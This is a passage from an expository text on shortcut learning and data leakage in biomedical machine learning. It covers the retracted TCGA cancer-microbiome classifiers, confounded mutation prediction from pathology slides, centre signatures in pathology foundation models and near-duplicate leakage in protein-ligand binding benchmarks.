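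The team counted the reads from 1,993 microbial genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples and trained classifiers to distinguish each of 33 types of cancer from all the others. Most were between 95% and 100% accurate. Other classifiers separated tumours from normal tissue or identified cancers using microbial DNA in patients' blood. The blood results suggested a new kind of cancer test, and Retraction Watch reports that the study was key to forming the start-up Micronoma.

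Accuracy can mislead here, as it did for the rare melanomas. Only 79 of the 18,116 samples originally collected were adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, so a classifier that never predicts it is right 99.6% of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, examined the published results for the most strictly decontaminated version of the data. Only five of the 33 classifiers were significantly more accurate than always giving the same answer. The adrenocortical classifier, one of the five, detected 96% of the adrenocortical tumours, and 71% of the samples it flagged were adrenocortical, so it must have found something in the data associated with this cancer.

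### Human reads counted as bacteria

Almost all the DNA in a tumour sample is human. The TCGA project had already compared each read with a human reference genome, and Poore and colleagues analysed the reads that did not match. This comparison misses many human reads. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, compared the leftover reads from 1,255 samples with a newer, complete human genome. They found that an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million of these reads per sample were human, depending on the type of cancer.

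These reads then went through Kraken, a program that assigns a read to a microbe if at least 31 consecutive letters match the microbe's genome exactly. The database held 59,974 microbial genomes but no human genome. Many of the bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts, which often contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Kraken classified human reads that matched these stretches as bacterial.

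Gihawi and colleagues repeated the count for 156 bladder samples, using only complete bacterial genomes and adding the human one. The three most abundant genera in the original data almost disappeared:

| Genus | Average reads per sample in the original data | Average in the re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

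The re-analysis changed both the filtering of human reads and the database, so the table does not separate their effects. An experiment on a single bladder tumour isolated the effect of the database. The researchers compared the tumour's roughly 12 million leftover reads with a database of 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts, and 1,434,287 read pairs matched. When they added the human genome to the database and compared the same reads again, only 10,792 pairs matched *Streptococcus*, so the missing human genome explains the difference.

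Wrong counts do not necessarily help a classifier tell cancers apart. If human reads inflated the *Streptococcus* count equally in every tumour, that count would be useless to a classifier. Tonkin-Hill (2023), in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, considered it unlikely that mutations change human DNA enough to give each cancer its own pattern of false matches. The number of leftover human reads could still depend on how a sample was processed, because TCGA used different versions of the human reference at different times. The false bacterial counts could then indicate a sample's source. But some of the classifiers' most important genera had hardly any reads, human or otherwise, so their usefulness must have come from a later step.

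### Different values for the same zero

Samples processed together in a laboratory form a batch, and batches differ for technical reasons. Poore and colleagues tried to remove these differences with two procedures. Voom puts the counts on a logarithmic scale, then supervised normalisation (SNM) estimates and subtracts the effect of technical variables such as the sequencing centre. All their classifiers used the normalised data.

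Voom was designed for the gene activity of a single organism, in which most genes produce at least some reads. In the microbial data, 60% of the roughly 35 million counts were zero. Because zero has no logarithm, Voom adds half a read to every count. For a microbe with *r* reads in a sample with *R* reads in total, it computes

log₂(10⁶ · (r + 0.5) / (R + 1)).

With r = 0, this gives about −1 in a sample with one million reads and about −3 in a sample with four million. Two samples that both lack a microbe can therefore receive different values, which SNM then shifts further according to the batch.

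Normalisation created a false signal from *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect crustaceans. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads of it, and that sample contained two. All 79 adrenocortical carcinoma samples had zero. After normalisation, 71 of those 79 had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other 17,546 samples had a value that low or lower. Classifying every sample at or below 3.078874655 as adrenocortical carcinoma therefore finds 90% of these cancers and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other samples. A sample in this range has a 48% chance of being adrenocortical carcinoma, compared with 0.45% for a random sample.

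The virus became the classifier's most important feature. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer give its importance score as 9,431, compared with 973 for the next genus. In their response to the letter, the original team argued that a difference of 0.006 in the normalised values was not significant. But these classifiers combine decision trees, which split samples only by whether a value is above or below a threshold, so a tiny gap can separate samples as well as a large one.

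A second example compares tumours with normal tissue in a kidney cancer called chromophobe carcinoma. The data included 51 tumour samples and 41 normal ones. For the bacterial genus *Thiorhodospira*, 85 of these 92 samples had no reads, while four tumours and three normal samples had one read each. These counts barely distinguish the two groups. After normalisation, however, the tumours and normal samples had almost completely separate ranges of values, and *Thiorhodospira* became the top feature in several classifiers.

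To test how accurate a classifier could be using only such values, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original team's code on the resulting table of 12,803 tumours and 66 genera. Across 32 cancer types, the median classifier detected 94% of tumours of its target type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen classifiers had AUCs at least as high as the originals. None of this accuracy could come from the 66 genera themselves, because no sample had any reads from them.

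### How a batch correction can add the label

Batch correction has the same problem as domain adaptation had with the COVID-19 X-rays. If one laboratory handles mostly tumours and another mostly normal tissue, making their averages equal also removes real differences between the two tissue types. Users of SNM therefore specify which technical variables to remove and which biological variables to preserve. If the preserved variable is the label, the correction uses the same labels that the classifier will later have to predict.

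Suppose laboratory A processes 90 samples of type X and 10 of type Y, while laboratory B processes 10 of type X and 90 of type Y. Readings for one microbe average 2 units higher at laboratory A because of its equipment. The microbe is unrelated to sample type, but by chance the X samples read 0.5 units higher than the Y samples within each laboratory. The correction treats this 0.5 as a biological difference to preserve. Since the share of X samples is 80 percentage points higher at A than at B, the correction attributes 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 units of the gap between laboratories to biology and subtracts only the remaining 1.6.

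The samples from A, 90% of which are type X, now average 0.4 units higher than those from B. A chance difference that came largely from the ten exceptions at each laboratory has affected all 200 samples. The remainder for one microbe may be too small to notice, but a classifier can combine the remainders for hundreds of microbes to identify the laboratory, and so predict the type. If both laboratories had the same mixture of types, the correction would subtract the full 2 units and leave no remainder.

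Tonkin-Hill showed both situations in a simulation with 200 samples, 500 species and four batches. He assigned each sample to one of two imaginary diseases that did not differ in any species. When the diseases were unrelated to the batches, SNM removed the batch differences and added no obvious signal. When some batches contained more of one disease, the corrected samples grouped by disease.

He later added a correction to his article, after the original study's first author pointed out that SNM had not received the cancer type. It had instead preserved the sample type, such as tumour, normal tissue or blood. The simulation is therefore directly relevant to the kidney classifier, which had to separate tumours from normal tissue, but it does not directly explain how *Hepandensovirus* came to indicate one cancer among 33.

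For the adrenocortical samples, the technical variables may have been enough to create the signal. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, point out that all the adrenocortical data came from the University of North Carolina. A shift specific to that centre would affect every adrenocortical sample. But nine other cancers also came only from that centre, so the centre alone cannot explain a value that is so rare in other cancers. Gihawi and colleagues could not determine which step went wrong. In a comment on the Retraction Watch article, Aaron Thomason reported that the original team's code had marked 58 nearly empty genera for removal, including *Hepandensovirus*, but that they had stayed in the data. This would explain why the feature was available at all, though the comment has not been peer reviewed.

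### Why the usual tests missed it

Cross-validation repeats the held-out test several times. Researchers divide the data into parts and test on each part in turn, after training on the others. Like a single held-out test, it exposes chance fits, but it does not protect against this artifact because the team had normalised all the samples together beforehand. In the two-laboratory example, the held-out samples from A have the same extra 0.4 units as the training samples from A. Likewise, held-out adrenocortical samples would mostly have the value 3.078874655. This happens even if no patient appears in both the training and test data.

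A sounder procedure estimates the correction from the training samples alone and applies it to the held-out samples without using their labels. A doctor testing a new patient would have to work this way, because the test is supposed to provide the diagnosis. The corrected data could still contain traces of the sequencing centre, so developers would also need an external test.

Small classes made the problem worse. To give adrenocortical carcinoma the same weight as all other cancers together, the training procedure copied its samples up to 230 times. A rule that captures 71 of the 79 samples therefore covers about 45% of the weighted training data. Learning that rule greatly improves the classifier's fit to the training data, even though 71 points are easy to overlook in a plot of all the samples.

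Features with almost no reads made the problem even worse. The number of reads of a common microbe varies enough between patients that it would hide a shift of a few thousandths, but for a microbe that no patient has, the shift is the only variation. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer suggest requiring a minimum number of reads, such as 100, before a genus can enter a classifier. With 1,993 genera, one might also dismiss a few odd ones among the top features as chance matches.

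The critics became suspicious because so many of the top features made no biological sense. The most important genus for identifying bladder cancer lives on seaweed, and the one for prostate cancer comes from hydrothermal vents on the sea floor. For cervical cancer, the top feature was a grapevine virus. A microbiologist could spot this problem in a list of the top features, but not from accuracy scores.

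### The defence and the retractions

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended the original conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. Their best argument against an artificial signal comes from new classifiers that they trained separately within each of seven sequencing centres, once on raw counts and once on normalised data. The two versions had equivalent AUCs and relied on similar genera. Normalisation cannot have affected the raw counts, so it cannot be the only reason the cancers were distinguishable.

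But the raw counts could still reflect other confounders, because samples sequenced at the same centre came from different hospitals and organs. Tonkin-Hill examined bladder tumours and head and neck tumours that Harvard Medical School had sequenced. He used normal tissue to remove each organ's background, then adjusted for the hospital, and saw no clear separation between the two cancers. In a larger analysis of 16 types of cancer, his classifier was right 6.1% of the time, about as often as random guessing. He cautions that such a strict correction may also remove real differences, so his result does not prove that the cancers have the same microbes.

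As a further control, Sepich-Poore and colleagues shuffled the labels or the samples, and accuracy fell. The classifiers had therefore used a link between the data and the labels, but that link was not necessarily biological, because shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the hospitals.

On the human reads, the team found human sequences in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes it checked, or about 1%. It also argued that the critics got lower counts because they used a human reference genome that did not exist in 2020. The newer reference does matter, and together with a cleaner database it reduced the microbial counts about 25-fold on average. But even a small percentage of contaminated genomes can greatly inflate the counts when millions of human reads are available to match them, and in the *Streptococcus* experiment the count fell 132-fold with the same filter. When the team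 removed every genus with a contaminated genome, the classifiers performed about as well as before. This suggests that the human reads corrupted the counts but were not the main source of the classifiers' accuracy.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, after it had been cited 610 times. According to the retraction notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, expert reviewers confirmed that some of the findings were affected and that the evidence no longer supported the corresponding conclusions. All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, the paper's corresponding author, said in a statement that the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions are true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

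More than a dozen other studies had used the data. One of them predicted patients' survival and response to drugs. Its authors retracted the paper after they repeated the analysis with an updated method and could not reproduce their results (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*). Another study had linked microbes to survival in adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer with the *Hepandensovirus* values. The journal *iMeta* issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about it, and the study's authors agreed to re-analyse their data.

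### What remains in the same tumours

Later analyses of TCGA find far fewer microbes. Ge and colleagues, in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, recounted the reads in 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. Some of the remaining microbes probably came from the laboratory, such as baker's yeast, a common contaminant in sequencing (ecancer, *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*). *Revisiting the cancer microbiome using PRISM* (2025) filtered contaminants and artifacts out of RNA data from eight types of cancer, in TCGA and a second collection, which removed most of the microbial content.

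Some associations still appear with the stricter methods. Zhu and colleagues name human papillomavirus, which causes almost all cervical cancers, and *Fusobacterium*, a bacterium that is more abundant in colorectal tumours than in normal tissue. For head and neck cancer, *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* (2026) compared bacterial abundances from TCGA with its own measurements, made with a different technique on other tumours of the mouth. The two sets of abundances were uncorrelated (−0.03) when the TCGA data were processed with the retracted paper's method, but had a correlation of 0.73 with another method. The TCGA sequences therefore contain information about bacteria that the original processing had obscured.

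The team behind the retracted dataset refined its methods for a later study of fungi in tumours, but Coster and colleagues (2026) found that one of the earlier problems persisted in the fungal data. Their paper, *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, lists three criticisms of the earlier work: human reads, artificial signals from the data transformation, and microbes not known to occur in humans. The persistent problem was probably the artificial signals, because the researchers corrected it with new batch correction and normalisation.

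Even correctly counted microbes may only indicate which organ a sample came from. Mouth bacteria would help a classifier distinguish head and neck tumours from breast tumours, but healthy mouth tissue contains them too, so they would not show that a patient has cancer. TCGA's normal tissue comes from people with cancer and may contain bacteria associated with the disease. Tonkin-Hill would therefore prefer to compare tumours with tissue from the same organ in people without cancer.

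## Tumour slides: predicting a mutation from what tends to accompany it

The Cancer Genome Atlas also holds microscope slides of its tumours. Pathologists diagnose cancer from such slides, and researchers train models to predict a tumour's mutations from them. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of research up to March 2026, covers 110 such studies for these cancers alone.

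A molecular marker is a property of a tumour, such as a mutation or a protein, that can determine which drug will work. To measure one, a laboratory has to sequence DNA or apply special stains. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* explains that these tests are expensive and slow, and that a biopsy sometimes leaves too little tissue for them. Pathologists need the standard slide anyway for the diagnosis. It is a thin slice of tissue in which one dye colours the cell nuclei purple and another colours most of the rest pink.

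### One label for billions of pixels

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, list three slide scanners that record one pixel for about every 0.25 micrometres of tissue. At that resolution, a piece of tissue 15 millimetres square becomes an image of 60,000 by 60,000 pixels. That is 3.6 billion pixels, about 70,000 times as many as in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. The label is a single yes or no for the whole tumour. It doesn't show which cells carry the mutation, or whether the mutation changes how the tissue looks.

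Developers usually cut the slide into small square tiles, but this does not give them more labels. GigaPath, a large pathology model, was trained on 1.3 billion tiles from over 171,000 slides, according to *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology*. That is about 7,600 tiles per slide, and all the tiles from one tumour share its label. A network already trained on other images converts each tile into an embedding, and a second, smaller model combines the embeddings into one prediction. Developers can train this second model only on patients whose marker status is known.

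### Testing within subgroups

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), a study led by the University of Warwick, examined what such models learn. It covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The researchers describe three kinds of model in their replies to the referees, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. CLAM gives each tile a weight and uses the weights to combine the tiles. SlideGraph represents the slide as a graph of connected regions. TITAN, which had learned from 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports, produces one embedding for a whole slide. The researchers added TITAN after a referee asked whether the problem was specific to their models.

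The researchers first measured which markers tend to occur together, or to exclude each other, in each collection of patients. They then computed the AUC separately within subgroups where the accompanying marker is the same for everyone, so a model that relies on that marker cannot use it to tell patients apart.

The BRAF gene is mutated in some colorectal cancers. These cancers often also show microsatellite instability (MSI), which arises when a tumour fails to repair copying errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* uses this pair as its main example of how a model that seems to detect BRAF mutations may be detecting MSI.

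Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients have a BRAF mutation, and that 50 of these 100 also have MSI. Of the 900 patients without the mutation, 90 have MSI. A model that recognises MSI perfectly and knows nothing else about BRAF would then make these predictions:

| | MSI (model predicts a mutation) | No MSI (model predicts no mutation) |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutation | 50 correct | 50 missed |
| No BRAF mutation | 90 false alarms | 810 correct |

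The model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random patient with the mutation above a random patient without it, with ties counted as half. In 50% · 90% = 45% of such pairs, only the patient with the mutation has MSI, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 50% · 10% = 5%, only the patient without the mutation has MSI, so the model ranks the pair incorrectly. The remaining 50% are ties. The AUC is therefore 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, which would suggest a moderately good BRAF detector. But the AUC is only 0.50 both among the 140 patients with MSI and among the 860 without it.

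The Warwick researchers found that AUC fell substantially when they tested BRAF predictions within groups of the same MSI status, and MSI predictions within groups of the same BRAF status. The models had therefore learned a mixture of the two. This matters for treatment because MSI predicts a good response to certain immunotherapies, whereas doctors treat the most common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the BRAF protein and related signals. In the example, the model would miss half the patients who might benefit from a BRAF drug, and 90 of the 140 patients it flagged would not have the mutation.

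### Tumour grade and TP53

The study found the same problem with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports that AUCs also declined within groups with a similar total number of mutations.

For grade, Nature Biomedical Engineering gives figures on TP53, another gene that is often mutated in cancer. The researchers trained two models on TITAN embeddings of endometrial tumours from TCGA. One predicted only TP53 and the other predicted several markers jointly. They then tested both on a second collection, CPTAC, and obtained these AUCs:

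| Patients | TP53-only model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| TCGA, all grades | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| TCGA, high grade only | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CPTAC, all grades | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| CPTAC, high grade only | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Within TCGA, both models kept at least three quarters of their above-chance performance when they could not rely on grade, so they had learned more than grade. But little of this carried over to CPTAC. Another TP53 model in the study had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA but only 0.36 on those in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in high-grade tumours in CPTAC. That can't fully explain the result, since a model that used only grade would score 0.50 among tumours of the same grade. Finer features of high-grade tumours may also have been associated with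 the mutation in opposite directions in the two collections, or the subgroup may have been small enough for chance to affect the score.

A fall in AUC within a subgroup does not always prove that a model used a shortcut. If a mutation makes a tumour grow more abnormally, a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and a comparison within one grade removes some of the real signal. One referee suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results. The researchers responded by training separate models within each grade of breast cancer. The AUC for TP53 fell from 0.84 to about 0.73, although these models also had fewer patients to learn from. Among White patients alone, the AUC for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that guides hormone treatment, was 0.85 overall and 0.66 in the lowest grade, so differences in ethnicity do not explain the falls.

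For certain markers, the models reached just over 80%, compared with around 75% for a prediction from tumour grade alone, according to the University of Warwick. The university calls these figures accuracy, but the study measured AUC, so they are probably AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.75. If so, grade alone achieves about five sixths of the models' improvement over chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. Pathologists already grade tumours routinely, so comparing a model with grade takes little extra work.

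### A link that holds in many hospitals

Microsatellite instability (MSI) is a real property of tumours. Its link with BRAF mutations exists in patients, like the link between melanoma and sun-damaged skin, so a different scanner or a better laboratory procedure wouldn't remove it.

An external test may not reveal this problem either. If another hospital has the same mix of patients as the example, the MSI rule will again score 0.70, and the developers may conclude that their BRAF detector works everywhere. It would still fail for every patient with a BRAF mutation and no MSI. As with the chest tubes in the pneumothorax X-rays, the developers would find the problem only by measuring the error rate in that subgroup.

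The strength of a biological link can also vary between populations. If only 20% of patients with a BRAF mutation at a third hospital had MSI, and everything else stayed the same, the rule's AUC would fall to 0.55. The AUC could rise where the link is stronger. The researchers make this point about external tests of the oestrogen receptor. Its link with grade differs between collections, so a higher external AUC does not necessarily mean that a model has learned the marker.

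More patients would help only if they included enough of the rare combinations of markers. Ten yes-or-no markers can combine in 1,024 ways. The Warwick study had about 2,050 patients per cancer type, or two per combination even if they were spread evenly. Real patients are concentrated in the common combinations, so the researchers doubt that larger datasets alone can solve the problem. They recommend that developers report results by subgroup and, for now, use the models to help decide which patients need a molecular test.

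### Pretraining and the signature of the medical centre

A foundation model is a large network that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. In pathology it usually learns from millions of unlabelled tiles, and a hospital then needs only a small number of labelled slides to train a classifier on the model's embeddings. Because the unlabelled slides can come from many laboratories, the model might learn to ignore differences in staining and scanning.

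The training method does not guarantee this. Many foundation models learn to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same image. Both crops have the same stain, so the stain helps the model match them unless the developers vary the colours during training. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, similarly explain that training without labels rewards any recurring structure in the images, and that technical traces recur just as tissue structures do.

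*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) measured how strong these traces are in ten public foundation models. It used 2,000 tiles from TCGA, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, with most centres supplying several types. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of Phikon-v2 identified the centre for 99% of the tiles and the cancer for 83%. For Virchow2, the figures were 96% and 79%. The two tasks are not equally hard, because some tiles show too little to reveal the type of cancer, but the figures for the centre are still far above the 20% or so that guessing would give.

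The study also asked which property matters more for the similarity of two tiles. For each tile, it looked up the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings and computed a robustness index:

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre).

Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h had 0.93 and Phikon-v2 had 0.74. An index near 1 is ambiguous, because neighbours that share both properties add equally to both counts.

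The embeddings could encode which centre a slide came from without causing any errors, so De Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each tile the most common label among its nearest neighbours. They looked at breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre were irrelevant, about one fifth of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. Logistic regression can learn to ignore parts of the embedding, which this classifier cannot, but it also tended to fail on the tiles that the first classifier had misclassified because of their centre. Some of that overlap may reflect tiles that are hard for any classifier.

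*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), by an overlapping team, presents a larger benchmark called PathoROB. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, the team tested 20 foundation models on around 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres. Each tile's hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. One model labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had associated the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

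PathoROB's version of the robustness index counts only neighbours that share either the tissue type or the centre, but not both. The index is the proportion of these neighbours that share the tissue type, so 0.5 means that tissue and centre are equally influential. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

Grisi and colleagues point out that an average of this kind can hide vulnerable tiles. They tested 20 pathology models on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node tiles with and without tumour from Dutch hospitals. For each tile, they compared its distance to the nearest tiles with the same tissue type from other centres and its distance to the nearest tiles with the other tissue type from the same centre. The resulting margin runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when tissue matters more. A selection of the results follows, including DINOv2-B, a model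 trained on ordinary photographs:

| Model | Tissue type identified | Centre identified | Median margin | Tiles with no positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 99% | 96% | 0.20 | 13% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98% | 93% | 0.19 | 9% |
| H0-mini | 97% | 93% | 0.17 | 18% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 98% | 99% | 0.01 | 47% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95% | 100% | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 97% | 100% | −0.44 | 99% |
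| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 92% | 91% | 0.05 | 35% |

All the models distinguish tumour from normal tissue well, so a developer who looked only at that score would hardly notice the difference between H0-mini and Hibou-L. Models with higher margins also lost less accuracy in tests where classifiers could use the centre as a shortcut. DINOv2-B, which was not trained on pathology slides, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 models that were. Training on tissue had improved those models' recognition of tumours, but it had not reliably made the centre less important.

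### Does more pretraining help?

BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more varied data did best on PathoROB, along with models trained on images and text together. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. But models trained on more data also differ in architecture and training method, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of the data. In tests by de Jong and colleagues, Virchow2 and UNI2-h were more robust than their predecessors, but Phikon-v2 was less robust than Phikon.

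H0-mini, a compact model trained to imitate a larger one, was more robust to staining and scanning differences than larger models, according to *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025). *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* reports that CONCH learned from 1.17 million image-caption pairs and Virchow2 from 3.1 million slides. Yet both had a median margin of 0.20 on Camelyon. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with older networks. The foundation models were consistently more robust, but medium-sized ones did as well as the largest or better. Pretraining on varied slides therefore probably helps, though the gains from size alone are probably limited.

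Targeted training can achieve more. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten foundation models to make them less sensitive to staining and scanners. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on other pathology tasks improved overall. Phikon-v2's index on Camelyon rose from 0.02 to 0.70, although the fine-tuning used no data from the five hospitals in that test. The older Phikon reached only 0.24. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings formed one cluster for the three hospitals that used the same scanner model and a separate cluster for each of the other two. The signature may therefore come more from the scanner than from the hospital, in which case a test at a new hospital with a familiar scanner would be too easy.

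Fine-tuning against scanner differences does not solve the BRAF problem. The robustness indices count tissue structure as the desired signal, and that includes the tissue changes that accompany MSI. A foundation model's features could contain no information about the medical centre and still supply a BRAF classifier with signs of MSI. Whether the classifier uses those signs or signs of BRAF itself depends on the labelled patients, in whom the two markers usually occur together. Training TITAN on 330,000 slides did not prevent this kind of error in the Warwick study. For example, its predictions of oestrogen receptor status were much less accurate among breast tumours with a mutation in another gene, CDH1.

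## Drug binding: models that recognise the molecule or the protein

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Researchers train models to predict how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, to help chemists choose which molecules to make. Just as a BRAF classifier can score well by recognising a marker that accompanies BRAF mutations, a binding model can score well by recognising the molecule or the protein and ignoring how the two fit together. It has these two possible shortcuts because each label belongs to a pair of a molecule and a protein.

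Chemists often express binding strength as a dissociation constant *K*, the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the protein's binding sites. Models usually predict pK = −log₁₀ K, so each additional unit means the molecule binds ten times as tightly. To obtain one such label, a laboratory must run an experiment with the purified protein and the molecule. Many models also need the three-dimensional structure of the complex (the protein with the molecule bound to it), and determining that structure usually requires growing a crystal. Physical simulations can estimate binding without an experiment, but the most rigorous ones are far too slow for large collections of molecules, as Kopko, Graber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks*.

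PDBbind, the usual training set, combines crystal structures with measured binding strengths. *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes* (Buhmann, Haddadin and colleagues, 2024) counts 19,443 structures in the 2020 release. Many proteins have only one measured molecule, and very few have more than 100. Eight well-studied proteins account for 1,857 structures, almost a tenth of the total, and one of them has 425. If each protein counts as one independent source of data, those 425 structures contain a lot of information about one protein and very little about how proteins differ. Kopko and colleagues found only two structures of APOE4, a protein variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and the molecules in them are nearly identical.

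The labels are also noisy. Many are IC50 values, which give the concentration of a molecule that halves a protein's activity and depend on the conditions of the experiment. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2023) reports that these values can differ by up to a factor of ten for the same protein and molecule. Some structures have missing atoms or atoms that are impossibly close together. PDBbind also stopped being freely available in 2021, according to *PDBBind Optimization to Create a High-Quality Protein-Ligand Binding Dataset* (2024).

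### Predicting the label from half of the pair

Some proteins in a dataset bind most of their molecules tightly, while others bind most of theirs weakly. Suppose that half of the variance in pK comes from differences between proteins and half from differences between molecules on the same protein. A model that gives every molecule its protein's average pK would then correlate with the true values at √0.5, or about 0.71. Yet it couldn't help a chemist choose between two molecules for the same protein, because it would predict the same value for both. Models given only the pocket, the part of the protein where molecules bind, can do about as well as some models that are also given the molecule.

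A model can also predict binding fairly well from the molecule alone. Larger molecules tend to bind more tightly, whatever the protein. Buhmann and colleagues trained a baseline on only the chemical features of the molecule. It had some success even on proteins absent from its training data, though less than models that used the three-dimensional structure of the complex. The researchers suspect that it had learned which chemical groups help molecules bind to proteins in general.

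That association could hold for new proteins too, so an external test might not expose the shortcut, just as testing at a new hospital might not expose the reliance on MSI. But a drug should bind its target and not other proteins, and a model that uses only the molecule predicts the same binding strength for every protein. Favouring large molecules is also unhelpful because large drug candidates fail more often.

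Buhmann and colleagues also gave a network both the pocket and the molecule but hid their relative positions. Hiding the positions made no consistent difference to the network's accuracy. The network may have inferred how the two fit together, or it may never have learned to use the fit. The structure-based networks did better than the molecule-only baseline, so they must have used the protein, but recognising the protein could have been enough to produce that improvement.

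### Near-copies in the standard test

Developers usually test binding models on CASF-2016, a set of 285 high-quality complexes that comes from PDBbind itself. Buhmann and colleagues counted how many test structures in this and other divisions of PDBbind contain a protein that also occurs in the training data:

| Test set | Structures whose protein is also in the training data |
|---|---|
| CASF-2016 | 281 of 282 |
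| Structures from 2019 onwards | 1,004 of 1,467 |
| LP-PDBBind | 3,526 of 4,751 |
| Low-Sim, their own division | 0 of 1,857 |

Testing on newer structures is only a partial fix, because chemists keep developing new molecules for old targets. A test that shares proteins with the training data can still measure how well a model ranks new molecules. But the test becomes much easier if the training data also contain nearly the same molecule in nearly the same pocket.

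Graber and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, searched for such near-copies and removed them from the training data. They call the result PDBbind CleanSplit. Their filter compares two complexes in several ways:

- The TM-score measures how well the two protein structures can be superimposed, and reaches 1 when they are identical.
- The Tanimoto score measures what proportion of their chemical substructures the two molecules share, also up to 1.
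- With the proteins superimposed, a distance measure gives the typical gap between corresponding atoms of the two molecules.

The team also considered whether the two binding strengths were similar. In one test complex and its counterpart in PDBbind, the molecules are identical, the TM-score is 0.99 and corresponding atoms lie 0.33 ångströms apart, a fraction of an atom's width. The pK values differ by 0.27, so a model could predict the test label that closely by returning the training complex's value, whereas good models have a typical error of more than 1 on CASF-2016.

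Comparing protein sequences could miss some near-copies. One test protein shares only 53% of its sequence with a larger training protein, but its structure almost exactly matches part of that protein. The pockets of the two proteins hold the same molecule in a similar position.

The team saw further signs of memorisation when it trained its own model, GEMS, on the original data. Cross-validation scores within the training set did not predict which versions of GEMS did well on CASF-2016. The versions that did best on the test used very little dropout, a technique that makes memorisation harder by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. More dropout improved the cross-validation scores but lowered the test scores. When GEMS was trained on CleanSplit, the versions with the best cross-validation scores also did best on the test, and they typically used more dropout. Memorisation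 had therefore raised scores on the original test, and a developer who used those scores to choose a model would have chosen the wrong one.

The study's preprint, *GEMS*, reports that the scores of leading models dropped significantly when the team retrained them on CleanSplit, while the GEMS model kept a high score. It concludes that existing models owe their performance largely to data leakage, meaning overlap between training and test data. Some of them still did well without the near-copies. When Kopko and colleagues trained GenScore, an established model, on CleanSplit, its predictions had a correlation of 0.807 with the measured values on CASF-2016. On a subset that the CleanSplit study had identified as independent, the correlation was 0.737, compared with 0.828 for the GEMS model.

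### LP-PDBBind: a limit on similar proteins

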